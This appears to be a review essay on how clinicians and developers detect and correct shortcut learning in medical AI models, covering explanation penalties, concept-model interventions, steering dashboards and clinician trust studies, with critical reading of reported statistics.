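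The researchers marked the patches automatically by dividing each image into areas of similar colour and selecting those that differed substantially from a typical "caucasian skin tone". This was quick, but on a collection with more varied patients the same rule might mark healthy dark skin as a patch.

| Training method | AUROC, images without patches | AUROC, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
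| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Penalty on the patch's contribution | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty did best, but leaving images with patches out of the training data achieved half of its gain on images without patches. That approach requires no explanation method, but it discards about half of the benign images. The gradient penalty's poor result may be partly due to limited computer memory, which forced the researchers to use small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings.

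Neither test covers the most dangerous mistake, classifying a cancer as harmless because there is a patch next to it. The collection has no images of cancers with patches, but *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* describes a test that creates them by blending real patches into images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and measures how the prediction changes. This test would check more directly whether a correction had made the model safer.

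Later tests did not reproduce the advantage of Rieger and colleagues' method. When Friedrich and colleagues applied their six methods to ISIC images from 2019, none improved on the uncorrected model's accuracy of 88.4%. The method of Rieger and colleagues scored 87.9% and the gradient penalty 88.1%. Adding altered copies of the images, which had worked well on the clothing images, scored 87.5%, so changing the training data doesn't guarantee an improvement either.

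Whether the model appeared to improve depended on the saliency method used. After training with Rieger and colleagues' penalty, the measured focus on the wrong areas fell from 35.2% to 5.4% with Grad-CAM but rose from 63.6% to 67.4% with LIME, which hides pieces of an image and fits a simple model to the results.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, got a clearer change from only ten corrected images. They covered each patch with skin copied from elsewhere in the image, which gave them pairs of images that differed only in the patch. Then they edited the weights in selected layers so that the image with the patch produced the same internal response as the one without it.

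Before the edit, the model was right on 87.5% of images with patches and 61.5% of images without them. Afterwards, it was right on 62.5% and 61.0%. The gap nearly closed only because accuracy on images with patches fell, and the model got no better at judging lesions. The edit is still a real correction because it removed the unfair advantage the patches gave the model and made its weakness visible, but a hospital would need better training data to fix that weakness.

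### One rule for every image

Dermatologists may find it easier to state a rule such as "never focus on rulers" than to mark thousands of rulers. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, built a system that accepts such rules. For each concept, such as a ruler or an irregular pigment pattern, they collected 70 images with it and 70 without. They then trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the network's internal features that best separated the two groups. A new image's score for the concept is how far it lies in that direction.

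The final prediction uses only the scores for 12 clinical concepts and five artefacts. A user's rule marks an artefact as irrelevant, and training penalises the gradient of the prediction with respect to that artefact's score. This applies Ross and colleagues' loss to 17 scores instead of thousands of pixels.

To test the system, Yan and colleagues assembled 3,576 real images into five datasets. In each dataset, every training image of one class had a particular artefact, but the artefact did not predict the class in the test images.

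| Artefact, and class that had it in training | Ordinary network | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% ± 0.8 | 83.2% ± 2.5 |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% ± 2.1 | 75.9% ± 1.4 |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9% ± 6.3 | 80.4% ± 6.8 |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3% ± 2.1 | 74.9% ± 1.5 |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% ± 0.7 | 62.2% ± 0.6 |

The improvement for dark corners is large. Among melanomas alone, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 85.0%, so the ordinary network had been missing most melanomas that lacked the corners. The gain for rulers, however, is well within the reported spreads.

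When Yan and colleagues constrained an explanation, the model's behaviour changed a great deal, probably because the model predicts only from the concept scores, so reducing one score's influence limits its use of the information in that score. The model may still use dark corners to some extent, because another concept's score can also contain information about them. The type of final layer also mattered. With a simple linear layer, the same penalty left accuracy at 47.1%.

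In a test on a separate collection with a range of skin tones, the researchers told the system to ignore dark skin. AUROC for patients with the darkest skin rose from 0.579 to 0.600, a gain about the size of the reported spreads. The training data had fewer than a third as many images of dark skin as of light skin, and adding a rule doesn't supply the missing images.

Developers can also deal with dark corners by adding them to training images. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a network trained on 6,126 images without dark corners and tested on 4,124 images with them. Adding artificial corners to the training images improved its results, mainly by reducing false alarms. Like tinting clothing at random, this works because the artefact appears with both diagnoses during training, so the model is less likely to associate it with either.

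### Clinicians find a leak in the notes

Clinicians can sometimes find an unsuspected shortcut in a model that is simple enough to read. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent turn clinical notes into yes/no questions and fit a simple model to the answers. Clinicians and data scientists reviewed the questions and the wrong predictions, changed the instructions or the data, and ran the agent again. Each review took one to two hours.

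One model predicted brain injury in children who came to the emergency department after a blow to the head, to help doctors decide whether to order a CT scan. The first version's AUROC of 0.92 surprised the team. One of its five concepts was a brain bleed, which doctors usually know about only after a CT scan. The team found that many children had already been diagnosed at other hospitals. Another concept was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a test of consciousness, so the model's predictions also depended on doctors' writing habits.

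The team removed the children with earlier scan results and restricted the questions to the patient's condition. AUROC fell to 0.90. The corrected model was more useful despite the lower score, because it could no longer rely on a diagnosis someone else had already made.

After the third round, the team found an AUROC of 0.93 at one campus but only 0.71 at the other, which supplied about a quarter of the patients. Giving the two campuses equal weight in training raised the lower figure to 0.80 and left the higher one unchanged. The team had already seen the campus results when it made this change, so new patients would provide a fairer test.

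A second model, for kidney injury after surgery, was tested on patients from a later period. Its first version considered only the patient's characteristics, and the team told the agent to include the type of operation and use more specific concepts. AUROC on the later patients rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Here the clinicians added missing evidence instead of removing a shortcut. Feng and colleagues didn't compare the result with an agent that ran for the same number of rounds without clinicians, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

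### Someone has to recognise the shortcut

The most convincing corrections broke the link between the shortcut and the label by blanking out the shortcut, balancing the groups or removing patients whose records revealed the label. Penalties on explanations also worked when the shortcut was simple or when the prediction had to pass through the penalised quantity. In every case, though, someone first had to identify the shortcut, which Dembinsky and colleagues could do because they had added the coloured squares themselves.

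Software can help with the search. Yan and colleagues grouped images by their saliency maps and found the dark corners, rulers and air pockets by looking through the groups. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar search in a model that takes both images and text. The researchers found the purple marks that dermatologists draw on lesions before a biopsy. They confirmed the shortcut by adding purple dots to images of plain skin.

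Such artefacts are common enough to be worth searching for. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) counts 9,187 images with darkened edges in the 2019 ISIC training set, more than a third of the total, along with 3,445 with ruler marks and 621 with ink.

Leaving the correction entirely to software can make a model's reliance on a shortcut worse. *CAMEO* (2026) uses a model's saliency map to decide which part of a skin image to treat as the lesion when making altered copies for training. Many of the images had a ruler in the top right corner, and the map consistently highlighted it. Without a fix, the altered copies would have treated the ruler as part of the lesion. The developers had to notice this and switch off the map in that corner, so the method also ignores any part of a real lesion there.

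A drain or a ruler is visible once someone looks for it, but Zhao and colleagues warn that shortcuts related to how a hospital takes or labels its images can be hard to detect even for experienced clinicians. A radiologist can't ask an agent to remove a difference in contrast that she has never noticed, and she is unlikely to notice it if all the X-rays she reads come from the same scanner.

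## What healthcare workers do when they are given control of a model

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers at a Slovenian university a model that predicts diabetes and asked them to make it more accurate by changing its training data. The participants included nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees, and 63 of them were under 30. The study mainly tested whether they could improve the model's score. A clinician can be good at that without being good at noticing when a model makes predictions for bad reasons.

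Each participant saw one of three dashboards. One described the training data, showing the spread of each measurement, unusual values and a score for data quality. Another described the model, showing the measurements that counted most and simple rules that approximated its predictions. The third combined the two.

Participants then had 15 minutes to change the data and retrain the model as often as they liked. They could edit the data by hand, for example by removing the blood pressure variable or excluding patients over 80. They could also choose from a list of problems, such as outliers or too few patients with diabetes, and let software correct them. After each retraining, the dashboard showed the model's new accuracy (the share of test patients it classified correctly). Accuracy started at 80%, and the researchers asked participants to finish with their highest-scoring version.

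| Dashboard | Participants | Share who raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 25 | 59.25% |
| Model only | 27 | 40% |
| Combined | 18 | 88.8% |

The first two percentages don't fit the group sizes. No whole number of people out of 25 gives 59.25%, but 16 out of 27 does, and 10 out of 25 is exactly 40%, so the paper has probably swapped either the sizes or the percentages. Bhattacharya and colleagues plot the final accuracies but give no average gain, so it is hard to judge how large a typical improvement was.

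The combined group clearly did better than the model-only group. Its lead over the data-only group is less certain, because the test statistic for that comparison corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, not the reported 0.004. A p-value of 0.04 is above the researchers' cut-off of 0.0167.

Uneven dropout may also have helped the combined group. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who skipped questions or didn't complete the task. If the three groups started at about the same size, the combined group lost 12 or 13 people and the others lost no more than six each. People in the combined group also reported the highest workload, so those who finished may have been unusually able or patient.

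Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that the heavier workload harmed neither, but a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

### What the accuracy score rewards

The model was trained on the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which dates from 1988 or earlier and has eight measurements for each of 768 women from one Native American people. The data is good enough to test whether nurses can use the controls, but it can't show that their edits would improve predictions for their patients in Slovenia.

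The researchers chose the dataset partly because it contains real faults that an expert could find. Many of its measurements have a suspicious number of zeros. One participant made sensible use of medical knowledge in suspecting that the zeros came from a problem in the system and not from the patients.

The larger problem is that participants could try many versions and keep the one that scored best on the same test patients. If every edit were useless and each retraining had an even chance of scoring slightly above the original by luck, $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%, of participants would find an "improvement" within three independent attempts. If the test set held a fifth of the records, one more correct prediction would raise accuracy by about 0.65 percentage points.

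Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since 75% of manual attempts in the combined group beat the starting accuracy, compared with 46% in the model-only group. But the attempts aren't independent, because someone who has found one lucky version can make small changes to it and stay above the starting accuracy. Testing the final models on patients whose results nobody had seen during the task would have shown how much of the gain was real.

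Asking people to maximise accuracy would also discourage them from removing shortcuts, which is the most important kind of correction. Removing a shortcut can lower the score, as it did for Feng and colleagues' model of brain injury in children, so a participant given the instructions from *EXMOS* would have had good reason to undo the change.

### Manual and automated steering

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, compared editing the data by hand with choosing automated corrections. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees online, gave everyone the combined dashboard, and limited each half of the group to one of the two methods. The task took ten minutes. The researchers' studies all steered a diabetes model (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024, *An Explanatory Model Steering System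 for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*), and this one again used the 1988 records.

In the manual group, 84% of participants raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the automated group. This difference of about six people could be chance. The final scores are better evidence of a difference between the groups. A randomly chosen participant from the manual group would have a more accurate model than one from the automated group about 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

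The manual group had to click significantly more but didn't retrain the model significantly more often. About 29% of manual changes failed to raise accuracy above its starting level, compared with 49% of automated ones.

Some manual changes made the model worse, and the participants who made them became sceptical of the approach. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't report how many there were. They also warn that direct control over the data can introduce bias or overfitting. The displayed accuracy may not show this. For example, if a nurse excludes everyone over 80 from the training data, the model may get worse for people over 80, but the overall score will barely change if the test set has only a few of them.

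In interviews with 30 more healthcare workers for *EXMOS*, six of the ten who had seen only the model dashboard feared that wrong changes could lead to poor predictions. Four of the 30 wanted colleagues to make or approve changes together. One of them suggested letting any user propose a change and having a responsible group of nurses and doctors try it out before accepting it.

### Whether clinicians notice a wrong reason

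Steering also depends on clinicians recognising when a model's reasons are wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

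The clinicians assessed two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

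The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the image regions behind each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density or body fat. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%, calculated, as The Hospitalist explains, by dividing correct diagnoses by total assessments.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
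|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

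This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to protect clinicians from a biased model, but weaker evidence about other explanations. A list with "aged over 80" at the top might be easier to challenge than a coloured patch over the bones, which doesn't make it obvious that the model is responding to age. The participants were also trying to diagnose patients, and clinicians whose task is to look for faults in a model might notice more of them. Designers of a system that collects corrections during ordinary work can't count on that.

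Later research mostly supports the finding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong, and two of those found a benefit. Both used explanations designed to make clinicians question the model, and one of them presented contrasting arguments.

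The two studies with negative results are worrying. In one, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made its classification wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations reduced the accuracy of 28 clinicians' breast cancer diagnoses. But the evidence is limited overall, since 33 of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer and the reviewers judged about 60% to have a high risk of bias.

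Clinicians don't always follow a model. In the review's only real-time trial, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with heat maps during their normal work and didn't change their diagnoses. Not following the model would protect patients from a biased one, but would also prevent a well-corrected one from helping them.

Experience partly protects clinicians from following a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experiment tested how radiologists respond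 to wrong answers, not wrong reasons, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong answer is unlikely to correct the model that gave it.

In Xu and colleagues' study of skin diagnoses, cited in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), experienced physicians also resisted wrong advice better than lay people. The type of explanation can matter too. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists in a study by Prinster and colleagues did better with explanations of the features in a particular image than with ones based on typical examples. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right.

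### Experts who corrected only the explanation

Clinicians are even less likely to notice a wrong reason if developers adjust the explanations to look medically sensible. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a system deployed in December 2022 to recommend insulin doses to doctors at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Three specialists reviewed its explanations for errors in the features and in the direction and size of their effects. Engineers turned the feedback into constraints and repeated the process until the specialists agreed that the explanations fitted medical common sense.

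The constraints apply only to the calculation that produces the explanation. This calculation fits a simpler formula to the dosing model's outputs, with an added penalty when the formula breaks a medical rule:

$$\text{mismatch with the dosing model} + \sum_k \lambda_k \times \text{violation of rule } k$$

This resembles an explanation loss, except that minimising it changes the coefficients in the explanation and not the dosing model. The recommended dose therefore stays the same, whatever the experts object to. The mismatch term keeps the explanation somewhat close to the model, but a larger $\lambda_k$ can increase agreement with the experts while making the explanation less faithful to the model.

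Before adding the constraints, the developers compared two standard explanation methods. One found no significant link between a patient's age and the contribution of age to the dose, and the other found no such link for kidney function. The developers took these results as signs that the methods needed improvement, because both factors matter medically. They may be right, but the dosing model may also have been handling age or kidney function badly. In that case, the original explanation usefully exposed a problem that the corrected one hides.

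### Trust after giving feedback

Correcting a system doesn't necessarily make people trust it, even though they often say they prefer systems they can correct. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 crowd workers to review a system that supposedly found faces in photographs. Everyone judged whether each of 90 results was right. About half also corrected the boxes around the faces, believing that the system would learn from this.

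The researchers had prepared the results in advance, so over three rounds accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%, regardless of what anyone corrected. People who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when it was improving. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 4% to 5% of the variation in the scores. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing the errors made the errors more memorable.

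Unlike the others, the people who made corrections did extra work and believed that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested these two factors separately in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, with 107 participants, some of them from the original experiment. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. The effects on trust and estimated accuracy were no longer significant, although the abstract presents both as lower.

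Two further experiments came closer to letting people correct a model's reasons. A program classified passages from textbooks as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most. The researchers had tampered with it so that words such as "hardware" counted towards history. Some participants could replace the highlighted words with better ones, some could correct only the answer, and others gave no feedback. Among 144 crowd workers and 94 computing students, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust.

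None of these experiments included clinicians. The closest evidence from healthcare is the comparison of manual and automated steering, in which Bhattacharya and colleagues measured trust before and after the task. Trust rose slightly in both groups, but not significantly. It also didn't correlate significantly with the accuracy participants achieved (0.21 in the manual group and 0.05 in the automated one). Since everyone had some control, the study can't show how much they would have trusted a model they couldn't change.

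### Disagreement, time and agreement with the model

Approval by a group of colleagues is a reasonable safeguard, but it requires experts to agree on what is wrong. *Enhancing physicians' radiology diagnostics of COVID-19's effects on lung health* reports that physicians rating the severity of Covid pneumonia on X-rays disagreed in 60% of cases. In 13% of cases, two physicians' ratings were at least two levels apart, enough to change a patient's treatment. Judging which evidence a model should use is probably harder than rating what an X-ray shows. One participant in *EXMOS* said that some hormone specialists might consider insulin important for predicting diabetes, while nurses don't. The data scientists who edited the loan model had similar disagreements.

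Physicians rating X-rays disagreed much less when they had help from an algorithm. In that study the algorithm made fewer errors than the physicians, so the change was welcome. But if a model is wrong, several reviewers who have all seen its output may agree on the same mistake, and their approval of a correction would be weaker evidence that it is right than it seems.

Explanations can influence experts in a similar way. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to rank the five most important signs that a patient was deteriorating. The clinicians then saw three kinds of explanation for a model's prediction and could revise their ranking after each. All three kinds changed the rankings and raised trust in the model. The model had flagged all five patients in the study as high risk, and an expert had checked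 that they looked high risk, so the results don't show whether clinicians would have trusted a wrong prediction less.

Clinicians who see a model's explanation before marking what the model should attend to may therefore repeat part of that explanation in their marks. Developers could reduce this problem by collecting the marks first, but clinicians could then not use the explanation to find where the model needs correcting.

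The task also takes considerable time. Participants in Brown and colleagues' study took an average of 48 minutes for five patients, including the questionnaires, and 23 of the 62 who started did not finish. Clinicians on a ward would not have to fill in questionnaires, but they would have to consider whether their corrections suit other patients, which participants in the study did not have to do.

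Steering can also make people more confident in what they already believe. One nurse in *EXMOS* said that "some approval or validation of the knowledge makes you feel more confident". Another participant trusted the system more because it no longer contained the extreme values they had removed. The dashboard's quality score is based on problems such as outliers, so removing outliers can raise the score even if the predictions don't improve.

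Honeycutt and colleagues found that this confidence can arise without any improvement in the model. Participants who were told that the face detector was learning from them rated the statement that it used their feedback correctly at 4.71 out of 7 on average, although it used none of their feedback. In the textbook experiments, every group thought the program had become more accurate over three rounds, though its accuracy stayed at 80%. The students also rated its explanations as more relevant by the end. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have been adjusting their own thinking to match the program.

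## Corrections made while a patient's case is being assessed

Some systems let a clinician correct something about the patient she is assessing, then recalculate only that patient's prediction. The trained model doesn't change, so she has to repeat the correction for the next patient with the same problem. By contrast, a nurse who removes patients from a diabetes model's training data changes the model for everyone.

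### Correcting a finding on a knee X-ray

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network that grades knee osteoarthritis in two stages. The first stage, $g$, turns the X-ray $x$ into ten numbers, each describing a finding (a concept) such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second stage, $f$, calculates the grade from those numbers alone:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

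If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she changes the number for that finding and the second stage recalculates the grade. The X-ray affects the grade only through the ten findings, so her correction changes an input that the prediction depends on.

On a grading scale from 0 to 3, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.418 for the best concept models and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the concept models' extra stage didn't reduce accuracy. Replacing two predicted findings with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

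Software, not a radiologist, made these corrections by inserting the values recorded in the dataset, starting with the findings that had helped most on other images. Radiologists also use these findings to assign the grade, so each correction supplied part of the reasoning behind the right answer. If a radiologist replaced all ten values, the X-ray would no longer affect the grade, and the model would just apply a fixed formula to her own findings.

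In one version, Koh and colleagues gave accurate findings very little weight during training. Inserting the true findings then made the grades slightly worse.

### Information hidden in a finding

Replacing a model's estimate of a finding with the correct value can make its prediction worse, because the estimate may also contain other information, a problem researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to the use of probabilities, such as 0.6 for a bone spur, instead of a yes or no.

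Suppose a model grades a knee by multiplying the value of a single finding, bone spurs, by 3. A knee has no spur but has severe cartilage loss, which the model doesn't include as a finding, and its true grade is 2. During training, the model may have learned to give such knees a spur value of 0.6, which produces a grade of 1.8. A radiologist who correctly changes the value to 0 lowers the grade to 0.

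*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that models tend to do this when the list of findings is incomplete. The hidden information can also be a shortcut, such as a hospital's image contrast. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning. A radiologist who sees a bone spur value of 0.6 can't tell what other information it contains.

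*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if corrections don't overwrite the extra information, for example because the model stores it separately. It proposes two conditions for this. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that a correction can still do any amount of harm when one condition holds exactly and the other almost exactly. The final stage may have learned to rely on a particular combination of the findings, including their errors, and the extra information, and a correction changes that combination.

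Verghese and colleagues were most concerned about partial corrections, because few users will check 50 findings. They trained models on bird photographs to predict well once every finding had been corrected. Even so, when they corrected the findings one at a time in random order, predictions in 91.2% of the orders were at some point worse on average than with no correction. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increased the error reduced that share to 51.4%.

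A model can also avoid harmful corrections by hardly responding to corrections at all. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore measured harm and benefit separately:

$$\text{loss after correction} = \text{loss before} + \text{harm} - \text{benefit}.$$

The researchers compared two ways of training models on breast ultrasound, one aimed at the average correction and the other at the worst. When both started from the same uncorrected predictions, the models trained for the worst correction had less harm in all 21 comparisons, but their benefit always fell by more than their harm did. On one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073.

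Lai and colleagues also tested the penalty that Verghese and colleagues had proposed. It made the bird predictions worse before any correction, which makes harm from later corrections look smaller. Lai and colleagues could get the same worst average harm, with better predictions, by shrinking an ordinary model's response to corrections to about 13% of its normal size.

The 21 out of 21 result makes the medical evidence look more certain than it is, because the comparisons share models and images. The models also recognised the findings poorly, and the result of a separate test on 146 patients was in the same direction but inconclusive. Still, a developer can't show that corrections help by reporting only that they rarely do harm.

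### Simulated corrections and real dermatologists

Most medical tests of concept models use a simulated clinician. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing wrong findings with true ones raised AUROC by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The test assumed the clinician already knew which findings were wrong.

*NeRD* (2026) describes a more selective simulation on skin lesions, in which the researchers corrected only cases that the model had diagnosed wrongly, so accuracy could not fall. Accuracy rose from 78.99% to 83.04% for a concept bottleneck model and from 80.76% to 85.82% for a newer method, which needed about a third as many corrections per patient. Even under these favourable conditions, the corrections fixed only about a fifth of the first model's wrong diagnoses and a quarter of the second's.

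In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on seven of them. They could correct the model's findings by moving a slider for each one and watch its diagnosis update.

Seven of the twelve participants used the sliders, making 93 changes. These generally made the findings more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses, and only 14 altered the diagnosis at all. Participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but the study was far too small to detect a modest benefit.

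Furby and colleagues suggest that using the sliders helped participants to trust the model appropriately, because participants agreed with its original diagnosis in 65.6% of the cases where they moved the sliders, close to its accuracy of 70%. But it is at least as likely that they moved the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. About half of the changes looked like experiments to see how the model would respond. Simulations that insert true values leave out this kind of change.

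### Sending feedback back through the network

Many image models predict findings alongside the diagnosis instead of before it, so changing a finding on the screen has no effect on the diagnosis. Shimaya (2026), in *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task*, describes a way to make such a model respond without retraining it:

1. The network turns part of an image into a list of features, $f$. From these it calculates both a malignancy score and a secondary prediction $y$, such as the type of edge a breast mass has.
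2. The radiologist enters the type of edge she sees, $\tilde{y}$.
3. The software measures the error between the two and works backwards through the network to find how each feature contributed to it.
4. It shifts the features to reduce that error: $f' = f - \alpha \, \nabla_f L(y, \tilde{y})$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift.
5. The network recalculates the malignancy score from $f'$.

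This is the calculation that normally trains a network, but here it changes the features of one image instead of the network's parameters. The dataset's labels stood in for the radiologist's answers. The table gives average precision, in percent, for detecting malignant breast masses or highly suspicious lung nodules.

| Feedback | None | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: shape | 59.2 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
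| Breast: edge | 63.2 | 64.7 | 63.2 |
| Breast: distortion | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Breast: BI-RADS category | 62.4 | 69.8 | 62.2 |
| Breast: edge, distortion and BI-RADS | 64.6 | 73.4 | 64.6 |
| Lung: calcification | 55.6 | 56.1 | 49.4 |
| Lung: spiky edge | 58.1 | 59.6 | 52.6 |

The large gains came from the BI-RADS category, the radiologist's rating of how suspicious a breast finding looks. This rating is close to a diagnosis, so the radiologist would be giving the model most of the answer. Shimaya compares the result with the model alone, but comparing it with the BI-RADS category alone would show whether the model added anything to the radiologist's judgement.

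Random feedback made little difference on the breast images, which is reassuring but odd given how strongly the method responds to true labels. On the lung scans, random feedback lowered scores by 6.2 points for calcification and 5.5 for spiky edges, far more than the 0.5 and 1.5 points by which true feedback raised them. A radiologist who is often wrong about these findings could easily make the model worse.

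Shimaya acknowledges that the method may rely too much on the human. In one example, feedback naming a feature typical of cancer raised the malignancy score of a benign mass. In the model that received all three kinds of feedback, the score rose by an average of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 in cases where the model had predicted BI-RADS category 3 or lower and the label was 4. This is a very large shift, because category 4 means suspicious, not cancerous.

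### Editing a written remark

*LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (Pandey, Jawade and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRACLE, a model that predicts complications after lung cancer surgery, using records of 3,094 patients at one American cancer centre. MIRACLE lets surgeons correct sentences, which they may find easier than correcting a list of categories.

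A language model reads a summary of 17 clinical facts, such as age and smoking history, and writes a remark about the patient's risk. Separate networks turn the clinical facts, 113 measurements from a CT scan and the remark into lists of numbers ($E_c$, $E_r$ and $E_m$), which MIRACLE combines:

$$E = 0.5\,E_c + 0.25\,E_r + 0.25\,E_m.$$

A final network calculates the risk from $E$. When a surgeon edits the remark, the software recalculates $E_m$ and updates the risk.

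An edit therefore changes only part of the evidence. If a surgeon deletes a sentence about smoking from the remark because the patient stopped 20 years ago, the smoking history is still among the clinical facts, which have twice the weight of the remark. She also can't use the remark to correct the CT measurements directly.

Adding new information through a remark may not work well either. During training, each remark described facts that the model also received directly, so it had no examples of how to use a fact that appears only in the remark. If the surgeon writes that the patient is frail, the score may change, but the training doesn't ensure that it changes by the right amount.

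On 200 test patients, MIRACLE's AUROC was 0.810, compared with 0.809 for a logistic regression. When 20% of patients without complications were falsely flagged, MIRACLE's three versions caught 71% to 74% of complications and the logistic regression caught 74%. Surgeons caught 45% at a similar false-alarm rate, but they had only the clinical facts, so it is fairer to compare them with a version of the model without CT measurements or remarks, which caught 58%.

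Surgeons also compared the generated remarks with their own and found that some of the generated ones omitted or overestimated important risks. Pandey and colleagues say this supports letting surgeons edit the remarks, but their main text reports no test of whether surgeons' edits made the scores more accurate. Such a test should also include edits that change only the wording, because the score may depend on style as well as medical content.

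### Sharing a diagnosis with a language model

A clinician can give a general language model feedback by typing her opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect of this feedback on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering.

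Each configuration listed possible diagnoses and next steps 20 times per case under three conditions. It received the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, or the case with misleading reasoning. The misleading reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, and its next steps were ones an inexperienced doctor might take. The instructions told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

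Expert reasoning made all 21 model configurations more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading reasoning made them less likely to list it, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of them. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning did not drop at all.

The two averages don't show that good advice helps more than bad advice harms. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could score perfectly by copying it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. All 21 configurations also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which takes more than copying. But choosing from an expert's short list is much easier than diagnosing without one. Telling the models which symptoms the expert found important, without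 naming any disease, would have been a better test of their reasoning.

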